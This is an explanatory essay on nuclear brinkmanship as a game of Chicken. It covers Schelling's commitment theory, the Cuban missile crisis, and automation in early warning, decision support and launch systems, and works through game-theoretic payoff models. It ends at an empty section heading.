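# Nuclear brinkmanship as a game of Chicken between automated systems

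## Nuclear brinkmanship and the automation of military decisions

Nuclear brinkmanship is a form of bargaining in which one nuclear-armed state deliberately raises a shared risk of disaster to make another back down. Strategists often compare it to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. The comparison dates from the Cold War, when people did most of the watching, advising and deciding. Armed forces now give some of that work to software, and researchers are increasingly studying how this affects brinkmanship.

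### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

Nine states have nuclear weapons, according to the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as reported by The News (2026). Much of how these states deal with one another depends on whether their weapons would survive a surprise attack. A state has a second-strike capability when its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate. States usually rely on missile submarines for this, because an attacker cannot count on finding them all.

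If two rivals both have this capability, the one that launches first destroys much of the other country and then loses its own cities to the weapons that survived. Hardly any dispute over an island or a border is worth that loss, so a leader who weighs losses against gains will not launch, and the rival's leader can work this out too. This situation, usually called mutually assured destruction, gives both sides a strong reason not to attack the other's homeland, but it also makes most other nuclear threats less credible. A leader who demands a concession under threat of nuclear attack is threatening to do something that would destroy their own country as well, so the target has good reason to refuse.

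The difficulty grows when a state promises to protect another state. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites Charles de Gaulle's doubt that the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

A threat can be meant to prevent an act, which is deterrence, or to force one, which is compellence. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose books of the 1960s shaped this field, coined "compellence" because he could find no suitable English word. "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966), explains the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road deters an oncoming driver, who then decides whether to collide with him. Making a parked car move is harder, because the driver must approach it so fast that he can no longer stop and only the other driver can prevent the crash.

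A deterrent threat can stand for years, whereas a compellent threat needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply but not enough to wait and see. The target must also believe that yielding will end the matter. If the threat is "Stay where you are and I won't shoot", each day without shooting confirms the promise, but a state that has just moved back a mile can't be sure it won't be told to move back another. Schwartz and Horowitz add that giving in to compellence is visible, and leaders dislike the embarrassment.

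Scholars disagree about how much nuclear weapons help states coerce other states. In a 2017 book, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found little evidence that the weapons are useful for more than self-defence, while Matthew Kroenig has argued that they can be effective tools of coercion. Much of the evidence on both sides consists of case studies and statistics on past crises, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that it is hard to establish cause and effect from such evidence.

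### The threat that leaves something to chance

The word "brinkmanship" is older than Schelling's work on it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017). Schelling explained how the practice could work between states that would never choose nuclear war. He devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) to what he called the threat that leaves something to chance, which is a threat to create a risk of war that the threatener does not fully control.

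He pictured two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since the rope would drag both of them down. But one of them can step closer to the edge or dance about on loose gravel, where the ground might give way although nobody wants it to. This move is credible because the climber who makes it accepts only some chance of death, and it puts pressure on the other climber, who now faces the same chance. Eventually one of them will find the danger too great and give in. Which one does depends on resolve, the highest risk of disaster a side will accept before it concedes.

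Schelling also used the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. As in brinkmanship, both sides suffer the disaster if it happens, and the prize goes to whoever seems readier to risk it. But in the plainest form of Chicken, the cars collide only if both drivers keep going, whereas the climbers in brinkmanship can fall while both are trying to stay up. This difference matters a good deal once machines are involved.

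The standard illustration is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval quarantine of Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles from the island. This was compellence, and it put American and Soviet ships where someone might open fire. The two governments then began to lose control of events. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and American warning systems produced several false reports of missiles. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to withdraw the missiles. In the theory's terms, he was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the risk. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) built a quantitative model of the crisis, and their results suggest that the two sides came very close to the brink.

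Still, none of those incidents started a war by itself, and each time somebody had to decide how to respond. Pauly and McDermott base their criticism of Schelling on this point in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023). They argue that leaders keep the power to choose, and that theorists have been wrong to assume brinkmanship works only if leaders lose it. The risk, in their view, comes largely from how people choose when they are angry, frightened or humiliated. A rival can never be sure that the person on the other side will stay calm, and that uncertainty gives the threat its force.

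Pauly and McDermott allow one exception, a doomsday machine that already exists when the crisis begins. With such a machine switched on, nobody would have to make the final choice. Milder forms of automation need separate treatment because militaries can use software in a crisis well before launch.

### Four places where automation can enter

Early warning is the first step in nuclear command and control, the system of sensors, communications, procedures and people that warns, orders and restrains nuclear forces. American warning systems are already semi-automated. They detect and track possible missile launches, and human operators interpret the results, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026).

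Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, and more automation could help prevent them. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other proposed systems would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect odd sensor readings that suggest a broken instrument. Judging what a launch means is harder. Agahi argues that telling a genuine threat from a harmless launch requires an understanding of the political and military situation, which the software may lack.

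A decision-support system is software that assesses a situation or proposes options while a person decides. Most current activity involves these systems. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI efforts go mainly into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It says AI in nuclear operations is "taking a back seat", though work continues in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command and control. American forces used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war with Iran.

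During that war, AI-assisted intelligence nearly caused a confrontation with China. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because intelligence indicated it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. An analyst working with AI had misidentified the cargo. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake, and one source thought the incident had almost started a war.

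Keating reads the case as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. That may be right, but CNN did not establish how the analyst had used the AI. Intelligence officers also made bad reports long before they had AI, as Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating. She worries that AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* identifies the related danger that opaque recommendations can tilt a decision-maker towards acting.

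Speed is a further difficulty with conventional weapons that act without waiting for orders. In the 2019 essay *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne observes that if both sides can move faster than a human decision-maker, each will feel pressure to automate. Brinkmanship relies on somebody losing their nerve. Payne imagines two machines, each able to escalate a confrontation by itself, and doubts that anyone could say when either would back down, since neither feels fear as a person does.

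Autonomous weapons can also raise nuclear danger without carrying a nuclear warhead. If they became good at finding and destroying an enemy's missiles or submarines, they would threaten its second-strike capability. SIPRI lists this among the ways AI outside nuclear forces could upset the nuclear balance.

The most extreme case is an automated launch system, which, once switched on, can fire nuclear weapons without a further human decision. The Soviet Union's Perimeter came closest, but it left the last step to an officer in a bunker. According to The News's account of the SIPRI yearbook, AI in today's nuclear forces appears to do supporting jobs such as maintenance and monitoring. However, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI is being integrated before safeguards are under way.

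### A human in the loop

The usual remedy is to keep a "human in the loop", which means that a person must approve certain actions before a system may take them. People who propose this for nuclear weapons tend to have in mind someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds that states generally accept this principle but have no common definition of human control and no settled way of putting it into practice.

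One problem is that the phrase fits nuclear launch much better than it fits early warning, decision support or fast conventional weapons. A rule that no weapon fires without a human order at least has a clear meaning. In early warning and decision support, a person is present throughout, and the danger is that this person believes something false. Humans were in every loop in the Chinese ship affair, for example. With fast conventional weapons, a commander may have time to approve an operation as a whole but not each act within it. A government could therefore keep its promise about launch even if its leaders based their decision on a faulty assessment, in a crisis that its drones had made worse.

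### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

Unintended escalation can be accidental or inadvertent. Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorised act. Soviet officers risked it when they shot down the U-2 over Cuba without permission. Inadvertent escalation results from deliberate acts that affect the other side in ways the attacker did not intend or foresee. If one side bombs bases to win a conventional war, and some of those bases also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may mistake the bombing for the start of a nuclear attack. The political scientist Barry Posen has argued that leaders are highly likely to respond when conventional attacks hit their nuclear forces, whatever the attacker intended.

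Automation could contribute to both accidental and inadvertent escalation. If a warning system mistakes a harmless object for a missile, the resulting escalation is accidental. It is inadvertent if a drone swarm does exactly what its owner wanted but frightens the other side far more than the owner expected. SIPRI has warned that states could trigger either kind by adopting AI too early. Some cases are hard to classify. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship, for example, they would have done so deliberately, but because of an error.

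The phrase "algorithmic game of chicken" comes from the strategic studies scholar James Johnson. His *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023) describes such a game as dangerous and argues that the added risk outweighs whatever a state might gain in bargaining. Schwartz and Horowitz agree about the danger but think the gain may be real. A computer does not take into account that using nuclear weapons would be irrational unless someone programs it to, so a threat that relies on a computer may be easier to believe.

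Automation may make threats more believable, crises more dangerous, or both. In Schelling's example of the climbers, a step towards the edge impresses the other climber only because the ground might really give way, so the two effects will probably often occur together. But either can occur without the other. A false alarm that the rival never hears about adds danger without making any threat more believable. If the rival believes in a launch system that its owner has secretly left switched off, the system might make a threat more believable while adding little danger.

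## The game of Chicken when a machine holds the commitment

Game theorists represent Chicken as a table of scores. They can use it to calculate how much a machine that never backs down would benefit its owner and how reliable it would have to be.

### The game in numbers

Two states, A and B, are in a dispute. Each decides whether to yield or stand firm without knowing what the other will do. If both yield, nobody wins and each scores 0. If one stands firm and the other yields, the winner scores 1 and the loser −1. If both stand firm, the result is disaster and each scores −C, where C is greater than 1 and measures how much worse the disaster is than losing. The table below sets C at 100 and gives A's score first.

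| | B yields | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A stands firm** | 1, −1 | −100, −100 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. If B is sure to yield, A does best by standing firm, because 1 beats 0. If A is sure to stand firm, B does best by yielding, because −1 beats −100. So there is an equilibrium in which A stands firm and B yields, and another in which B stands firm and A yields. Each side prefers the one it wins, and we can't tell from the scores which one to expect.

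The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. Suppose B stands firm with probability p. If A yields, it scores −1 when B stands firm and 0 when B yields, which averages −p. If A stands firm, it scores −C with probability p and 1 with probability 1 − p, which averages 1 − p − Cp. A will choose at random only if the two averages are equal, which happens when Cp = 1, or p = 1/C. The same reasoning applies to B, so A also stands firm with probability 1/C. With C = 100, each side stands firm 1% of the time, they collide in 1 crisis out of 10,000, and each scores −0.01 on average.

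All of that −0.01 comes from collisions, since each side wins as often as it loses. Oddly, a worse disaster makes the game safer. If C rises to 1,000, the sides collide once in a million crises and the average loss falls to 0.001. Each side's odds of standing firm also depend on the other side's losses, because A has to stand firm just often enough to leave B indifferent. If B would lose 200 in a collision and A only 100, B stands firm twice as often as A, although B has more to lose. The mixed equilibrium is more useful as a baseline for what two evenly matched sides can expect when neither can commit itself than as a forecast of how leaders behave.

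### Throwing out the steering wheel

A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car, an idea that Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, trace to Schelling's *Arms and Influence*. Once the wheel is gone, the other driver has to choose between −1 and −100, and swerves. Having fewer options helps the first driver only because it changes what the other driver does.

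The strategist Herman Kahn often shares the credit for this image. Kahn called escalation a "competition in risk-taking", and a review of his *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books likened it to the teenage game. The New Statesman describes a related trick, pretending to be drunk. Both tricks are meant to convince the other driver that appealing to good sense will fail.

Throwing out the steering wheel is risky because the other driver may be crazy, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. If the other driver has probability q of standing firm whatever happens, throwing out the wheel scores 1 with probability 1 − q and −100 with probability q, an average of 1 − 101q. With q at 5%, that is about −4. But doing nothing is also risky, according to the slides, because the other driver may then throw out their wheel.

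Strategists have looked for ways a state could commit itself as a driver in Chicken does by throwing away the steering wheel. In the introduction to *Untied Hands*, the political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) calls this "tying hands" and traces it to an essay Schelling published in 1956. Schelling wrote that a state that wants to be believed should leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". It might do this by signing an alliance treaty or by stationing a few soldiers where an invader would have to kill them.

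Schwartz and Horowitz argue that most such measures are incomplete. A government can put missiles on high alert, threaten war in public or give launch authority to junior officers, but somebody still has to decide to fire, and that person may refuse, whereas a computer would not. They quote Reiter's remark that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal". An automated launch system is therefore the closest a nuclear state could come to throwing away the steering wheel.

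### What the machine is worth

A machine can malfunction, unlike a missing steering wheel. Suppose that before the crisis each side can install a machine that always stands firm but, if the rival yields, still triggers the disaster by mistake with probability e.

If only A installs a machine and B knows about it, B yields. A then scores 1 with probability 1 − e and −100 with probability e, the chance that the machine misfires, for an average of 1 − 101e. Without the machine, A could expect −0.01. The machine is therefore better only if e is below 1%. For other values of C the limit is 1/C, which is also the probability of standing firm in the mixed equilibrium. The two are equal because relying on a machine that may misfire is the same gamble as standing firm against a rival who may also stand firm.

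A state that expects to lose will accept a less reliable machine. If A would otherwise yield and score −1, the machine improves its expected score as long as e is below about 2%. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) likewise suggest in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state with weaker conventional forces, or one that is losing on the battlefield, may turn to automated launch. They also expect automation to be especially tempting for a state that fears a first strike could kill its leaders.

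A C of 100 is low for a nuclear war over an island. If the war would be a million times worse than losing the island, the machine must misfire less than once in a million crises. Even the 1% limit would be hard to check. To be 95% confident that a machine errs in fewer than 1 crisis in 100, its owner would need about 300 realistic trials without an error. Nobody has close to 300 real nuclear crises to test it on, and simulated ones would be only as realistic as their designers' guesses.

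The limit also applies to the total chance of a fatal error over the whole time the machine is switched on. A machine with a 0.2% chance of a fatal error each year looks good enough for a one-year crisis, but over ten years the chance is about 2%.

If both sides install machines, neither can yield, and they collide. The next table shows the payoffs from installing or not installing a machine when e is 0.1%. If neither side installs one, the table uses the expected payoff of −0.01 from the mixed equilibrium.

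| | B does not install | B installs |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not install** | −0.01, −0.01 | −1.099, 0.899 |
| **A installs** | 0.899, −1.099 | −100, −100 |

Deciding whether to install a machine is itself a game of Chicken. Each side would like to be the only one with a machine, but would rather be the only one without one than have both sides install them. The contest now takes place earlier, when the sides decide whether to install, but who wins is still unsettled.

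The option to install a machine also makes the contest more dangerous. In the mixed equilibrium of the earlier game, where each side decides whether to install one, each does so about 0.9% of the time. Disaster then occurs in about 1 crisis out of 5,000, whether from two machines, one machine that misfires, or two stubborn leaders with no machines. That is twice the risk when neither side could build a machine, and each side's average score falls to about −0.02. Even if the machines never misfired, the risk would still be about 1 in 5,000, because a more reliable machine is more tempting to install.

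The result changes if A installs first and B sees it. B then goes without and yields, because installing too would lead to a collision. Installing first is worth almost the whole prize, so each side has a reason to hurry and may skip the testing that would have kept e low.

### What the rival has to know

So far B has known about A's machine. Now suppose A installs it in secret. B still stands firm 1% of the time because it doesn't know about the machine, and whenever it does stand firm, the two collide. The machine gains A nothing in bargaining. With e at 0.1%, it raises the chance of disaster from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 90 and lowers A's average score from −0.01 to −0.11.

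Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) satirizes this mistake. The Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine that will destroy humanity if anyone attacks, but has not yet announced it when a deranged American general sends bombers. According to Reiter, Kubrick consulted Schelling while working on the script. In the film, Dr. Strangelove explains that the machine deters because its "automated and irrevocable decision-making process" rules out human meddling. His explanation is sound, but the machine can deter an attack only if the other side knows about it beforehand.

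B also has to learn of A's machine in time to respond. The news is useless if it arrives after B has installed its own machine, or after B's troops have crossed the line that sets off A's. Kahn addressed this problem in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) with an imaginary "Doomsday in a Hurry Machine", which would tell possible attackers in advance which acts would trigger it, according to *Herman Kahn*, the collection of his work by Wohlstetter (2010).

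B also has to believe what it hears, though perhaps not with much confidence. In the first table, B does better by yielding whenever it thinks the probability that A will stand firm is above 1/C. If C = 100, anything above 1% is enough. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly argue, without giving numbers, that a claim to have automated launch might work even if the target only thinks it may be true. I would not rely on the 1% figure, however.

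Almost any nuclear state could raise a suspicion that small, and so could its rival. Each would then have a reason to yield and a reason to exploit the other's yielding.

The possibility of bluffing makes it harder for A to convince B that its machine is real. If B believes a bluff, A scores 1, compared with 0.899 for a real machine that misfires 0.1% of the time. If B stands firm, a bluffer can still back down. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise that states may therefore claim to have such systems, and a sensible rival will discount the claim. Showing the rival the source code would help, but they think governments are very unlikely to do so, since an enemy might find a weakness in it.

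To persuade a rival that the system exists, a state could test it where others can see, or announce it publicly and so stake its leader's reputation on the claim. Spies might confirm the claim, and a rival might find it easier to believe of an autocrat who distrusts the army. All of these are evidence that there is a machine, but it is hard to see how any of them could prove that nobody can switch it off.

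A machine with an off switch is a much weaker commitment than one without. If B thinks A has kept a secret override, B can stand firm and wait for A to use it. A would use it, since backing down (−1) is better than war (−100). But any careful leader would want an override because the machine might be wrong.

In a book about this reluctance, Reiter argues that leaders hate to give up the freedom to stay out of a war they do not want, and that when they do tie their hands, they tie them as loosely as they can. They prefer to "sink costs", spending money or effort on a commitment before anyone challenges it, because this shows they are serious and leaves them free to back down. In the chapter *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), Reiter concludes that no state, including the Soviet Union with its Perimeter system, has ever given a computer the power to carry out such a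 commitment.

Reiter argues that leaders avoid some of these devices because the devices would bind them. He does not claim that the machine would fail, so his disagreement with Schwartz and Horowitz is mostly about whether any leader would accept being bound. *Untied Hands* (2025), Reiter's essay introducing the book, cites recent conflicts that stopped well short of a wider war, including the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. This record fits Reiter's view, but it would also fit the view that states run small risks of disaster. If only one crisis in 5,000 ends in a collision, there would probably not have been one yet.

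### A machine that only retaliates

The term "doomsday machine" can refer to either of two devices that Kahn named separately. His Doomsday Machine would respond automatically to serious provocations short of a direct attack on the United States, while his Homicide Pact Machine would respond only to a direct nuclear attack.

A machine that only retaliates does not help its owner win the dispute in the first table, because B can stand firm over an island without triggering it. For the same reason, two rivals can both own such a machine without causing a disaster, unless one misfires. If each machine has a 0.1% chance of misfiring, the chance of disaster is about 0.2%, whereas disaster is certain with two machines that always stand firm.

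The machine protects its owner against a surprise attack that might kill its leaders or cut their communications. A surprise attack and a misfire are about equally disastrous, so the machine is worth having only if it reduces the chance of an attack by more than e, the chance of a misfire. A state whose submarines would survive a first strike has little to gain from such a machine. According to Wohlstetter, Kahn reported that most people preferred a system that was open to a clever attack but safe from accidents over an invulnerable one with a 1% risk of accidental war.

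Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents and controllable. A machine that nobody can stop may do well on the first three, but it is not controllable in any useful sense. Kahn also worried about how allies would see a threat of general war over minor provocations: "If credible, the threat is too dangerous to be lived with." That objection is strongest against a machine that enforces its owner's demands in every dispute.

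The difference between the two devices depends on the trigger, which the owner can change. A state could seize part of a neighbour's territory and then set its machine to fire at anyone who tried to take it back. The machine would still only "respond", but the state would be using it to keep the territory it had seized. Schwartz and Horowitz worry about this use in particular, because most arguments for automated retaliation assume that the owner is defending itself.

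An adversary that knows what will trigger a launch has less reason to test its opponent's nerve, so clear triggers may shorten the dangerous period. Johnson discusses Schelling's "little black box", a launch device of this kind whose response depends on what the adversary does. Johnson also suggests that a leader may lose less face by stepping back from a danger outside both sides' control than by giving in to a rival. This would bring the loser's −1 in the first table closer to 0, which makes little difference there because −1 is already far better than −100. It could matter to a leader who finds humiliation worse than the table assumes.

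### Programs that can read each other

In theory, machines could also help rivals avoid a collision. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of program equilibrium. Each player hands its choice to a computer program, which reads the other players' programs before choosing, as *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* explains.

In Chicken, both sides could submit the same short program, which yields if the other program is identical to it and otherwise stands firm. Because the programs match, both sides yield and each scores 0, which is slightly better than −0.01 and carries no risk of collision. Neither side can gain by submitting a different program, because its opponent would then stand firm and it could do no better than yield and score −1.

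Comparing the programs' texts letter by letter means that neither program has to predict the other. If A's program tried to predict what B's would do while B's tried to predict A's, each would have to predict the other's prediction, and they might never finish. But two programs that do the same thing do not match if their texts differ by even one comma. Both sides then stand firm, and in Chicken each side loses 100.

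Reading the other program does not protect a flexible player from a stubborn one either. A program that reads its opponent and picks the best reply will yield to a program that always stands firm. The matching program avoids this by not picking the best reply, so it too must stand firm even when that leads to a collision.

Military software does not meet the basic condition, because governments keep it secret. Even if two governments exchanged code, neither could be sure that the other was running the version it had shared, or that the other would not replace that version the next day. Machine learning adds to the problem. Schwartz and Horowitz describe machine-learning systems as particularly opaque, so B might have A's complete program and still not know what it would do in a crisis.

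Secrecy harms threats less than it harms cooperation. A machine that always stands firm can work even if B only suspects that it exists, whereas the matching program needs the exact text of its counterpart. Given the secrecy that armed forces practise, machine commitments are better suited to coercing a rival than to cooperating with one.

### More than two players, more than two moves

The calculations above treat each state as a single driver, but in a real state a president may decide to yield while a local commander, who has not heard or does not agree, keeps going. The shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba was an act of this kind. According to Johnson, leaders tend to see their adversaries as more centralised and disciplined than they are, so they may read such an act as a decision by the rival's government.

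A machine that always stands firm is especially badly suited to a rival like this, whose government may fully intend to yield but fail to make everyone on its side do so. Suppose that ten commanders or allies on B's side could each cross the line that triggers A's machine, and that each has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them crosses it is then almost 10%. Even if A's machine never misfires, A's average score is about −8.7, far worse than having no machine.

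A's side has the same problem, because the leader who orders the machine, the engineers who build it and the officers who maintain it may want different things. An officer who can cut the power can still make A swerve, whatever the leader has announced. A leader who expects to lose office or be killed after a defeat may put a much lower value on C than the population does.

Crises also offer more choices than yielding and standing firm. Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba was a third option that put pressure on Khrushchev but left both men time to think and further moves to make. A machine with a single fixed response would have removed many of those moves, including some that both sides might have preferred to yielding or standing firm.

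The two-move game also fits poorly with Kennedy's own view of the danger. The slides from MIT OpenCourseWare quote his estimate that the chance of nuclear war had been "between one out of three and even". For the mixed equilibrium to produce a collision one time in three, C would have to be about 1.7, which would mean that each side considered nuclear war less than twice as bad as backing down. Kennedy may have been wrong about the odds. Reiter thinks the crisis was much less dangerous than people commonly believe. Or the danger may have come from something that a single choice between two moves leaves out. Dixit and colleagues model the crisis as a dynamic game of Chicken, in which the two sides' choices unfold over time.

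## Models of brinkmanship as shared risk

Drivers in a game of Chicken choose only once, whereas either Kennedy or Khrushchev could have given way on any of the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Theorists have therefore built models in which a shared risk of disaster grows until one side concedes or the disaster happens. Analysts can use these models to work out how much risk a side should accept, and what changes when some of the risk comes from machines that neither leader directs.

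### Why the threat has to be a probability

If a threat were certain to work, its size would not matter, because nobody would have to carry it out. Dixit and colleagues point out that in reality the opponent may defy the threat, or the disaster may happen by mistake even if the opponent complies. A careful leader therefore wants the smallest threat that will work. Nuclear war cannot be made small, but a leader can reduce the threat by creating only a chance of war, as Kennedy did with the quarantine.

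A simple threat also doesn't explain why the crisis began. If Khrushchev had known that Kennedy would force the missiles out, he would have had no reason to send them. Dixit and colleagues infer that he thought the Americans might put up with them, as he had put up with American missiles in Turkey. They conclude that a model of the crisis needs two features that plain Chicken lacks. Neither side knows exactly what the other stands to lose, and neither can stop the risk of catastrophe from rising except by conceding.

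The political scientist Robert Powell spent much of his career on models of this kind. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) asks why the threats of two states that can destroy each other do not cancel out. Building on Schelling, he answers that one state may be willing to run more risk than the other. Such a state need not be reckless, since it may hate raising the risk but hate backing down more. Richard Betts and Marc Trachtenberg, who studied Cold War crises, thought the theory predicted leaders eager to run risks, but they found reluctant ones. Powell thinks they misread the theory and that reluctant leaders fit it well.

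### The most risk a side will accept

Let winning be worth 1, conceding 0 and disaster −L. Suppose a side knows that its rival will concede if the side runs a risk r of disaster. Running that risk yields 1 with probability 1 − r and −L with probability r, an average of 1 − (1 + L)r. This is better than conceding if r is below 1/(1 + L). The limit is 5% if disaster is 19 times as bad as winning is good, and 0.1% if it is 999 times as bad.

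Powell calls this limit the state's resolve. If winning is worth W, disaster costs D and conceding has its own cost S, the limit is (W + S)/(W + D). It rises with the value of winning and the cost of conceding, and falls as disaster gets worse. In the earlier table, where winning scored 1, conceding −1 and disaster −100, the limit is 2/101, or about 2%, the same error rate that a side expecting to lose would accept in a machine.

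The limit assumes that the rival is sure to give up. If the rival will give up only half the time, and the side will otherwise have to concede after all, then with L at 19 the most risk worth running drops from 5% to about 2.6%. How much risk a side should run therefore depends on both its own limit and its guess about the other side's.

### What the two sides do not know

Powell shows how much depends on each side's guess about the other's limit by starting with a case where neither has to guess. Suppose A's limit is a 5% risk, B's is 8%, and both know this. A can't win, because B will always go a little further. Since A would have to concede eventually, it does better to concede before running any risk, so there is no crisis. The same holds if the two sides know only which of them has the higher limit.

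Crises happen when the balance of resolve is uncertain. Each side may then think it is probably the more resolute and escalate, expecting the other to back down. Powell (1988) modelled this as sequential bargaining in which each state is unsure of its adversary's resolve, and he developed the approach in a 1990 book, *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*. At each point a state can quit or accept a somewhat greater risk. The crisis ends when one state quits or events run out of control. How far it goes depends on each state's beliefs as well as its resolve, so a fairly timid state may push quite hard if it thinks its rival is even more timid.

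The Cuban model of Dixit and colleagues has thirteen steps, one for each day of the crisis. Each side knows how much harm a catastrophe would do to itself, but knows only the range of possible harm to the other side. In equilibrium, a side concedes if the harm it would suffer exceeds that day's cut-off. The cut-off falls as the risk rises from day to day, so the sides with most to lose concede early. A side that has not conceded by the tenth day has therefore shown that it is tougher than average. Some sides never concede, because they would find catastrophe no worse than losing. If neither side has conceded by the last day, catastrophe is certain.

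In *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, Kenkel and Schram (2024) prove that the more resolved side runs greater risks and does better on average in a whole class of games, which they call contests of nerves. This holds whatever the order of moves and however much the players bluff. They find the same pattern in every model in Powell's 1990 book in which escalation is a matter of chance.

They illustrate it with a defender whose rival has just seized something worth 1. The defender can make a safe move, which carries a 5% risk of war and otherwise recovers 0.4, or a bold one, which carries a 20% risk and otherwise recovers 0.75. If war breaks out, a less resolved defender loses 2 and a more resolved one loses 1. The average scores are as follows.

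| | Safe move | Bold move |
|---|---|---|
| **Less resolved defender** | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| **More resolved defender** | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The more resolved defender makes the bold move and gets 0.40, while the less resolved defender makes the cautious one and gets 0.28. The challenger does not know which defender it will face, but it goes ahead because an equal chance of getting 0.52 or 0 is better than not challenging.

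### When the pace of escalation makes no difference

*Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence: The Neutrality of Escalation* (Nalebuff, 1986) treated a nuclear crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides lose something every moment they hold out. A small example shows how the speed at which risk builds up can be neutral, meaning that it doesn't change the chance of war.

Suppose two evenly matched sides both have an L of 19, and disaster becomes more likely by 1% for each day that neither concedes. A side will wait a little longer only if the chance that its rival is about to concede makes up for the chance of disaster. Since disaster is 19 times as bad as winning is good, each side has to be 19 times as likely to concede as disaster is to strike. So for every 39 crises, 19 end when A concedes, 19 end when B concedes, and one ends in disaster. This is the counterpart of the mixed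 equilibrium in the single-choice game.

The chance that a crisis ends in disaster does not depend on how fast the risk builds up. If it built up at 1% an hour instead of 1% a day, both sides would concede 24 times as fast. The average crisis would last about two and a half hours instead of two and a half days, and one in 39 would still end in disaster. A state therefore could not make war less likely just by escalating more slowly, because both sides would hold out longer.

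The example works only because each side can see the risk growing and can concede at any moment. Automation could well make the risk grow by the hour, too fast for people who need a day to reach a decision.

### Trading military power against risk

In the models described so far, military strength hardly matters. Either side can raise the risk, and the stronger one has no advantage. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, thought this was largely an assumption of the theory that conflicted with actual crises in which leaders seem to have traded off power against risk. Sending more troops makes a state more likely to win the local fight but may also make nuclear war more likely.

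In Powell's 2015 model, the challenger first decides how much force to use, which sets its chance of winning a conventional war. The defender then decides how likely such a war is to turn nuclear. A challenger that expects a resolute defender uses less force. Powell also finds that when extra force adds a lot of risk, intense fighting becomes less likely and low-level fighting more likely. This is a version of the stability-instability paradox, the idea that fear of nuclear war can leave room for smaller conflicts. The 1999 Kargil War, in which India and Pakistan fought with some restraint, fits the model.

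Peter Schram, a political scientist at Vanderbilt, doubts two assumptions of models that treat brinkmanship as shared risk. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), he argues that more force does not always mean more risk, because a large and rapid deployment can end a war quickly, leaving less time for something to go wrong. He thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so forcefully even though its leaders worried about a confrontation with the West. In an appendix, he also questions whether a challenger can see the level of nuclear risk a defender sets. A defender could bluff about that risk, as it could about an automated launch system, more easily than it could fake troops.

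Another reason to include armies in these models is that they can achieve military objectives directly. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear rival by conventional means if it has a military option that works without crossing certain thresholds, and strong nuclear forces for retaliation. Kenkel and Schram make a similar point about Western arms for Ukraine. Although the deliveries carried some risk of a wider war, Western governments sent them to help Ukraine fight, not to frighten Russia with that risk.

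When actions like these have costs of their own, a more resolved state may no longer take the greater risk. Kenkel and Schram rework their example so that the safer option has a low cost for the more resolved defender, while both options have a high cost for the less resolved one. The more resolved defender now takes the 5% risk and the less resolved one takes the 20% risk. A state with good drones and poor nuclear forces, or the reverse, might therefore behave quite differently from what its resolve alone would suggest.

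### A risk that nobody chose

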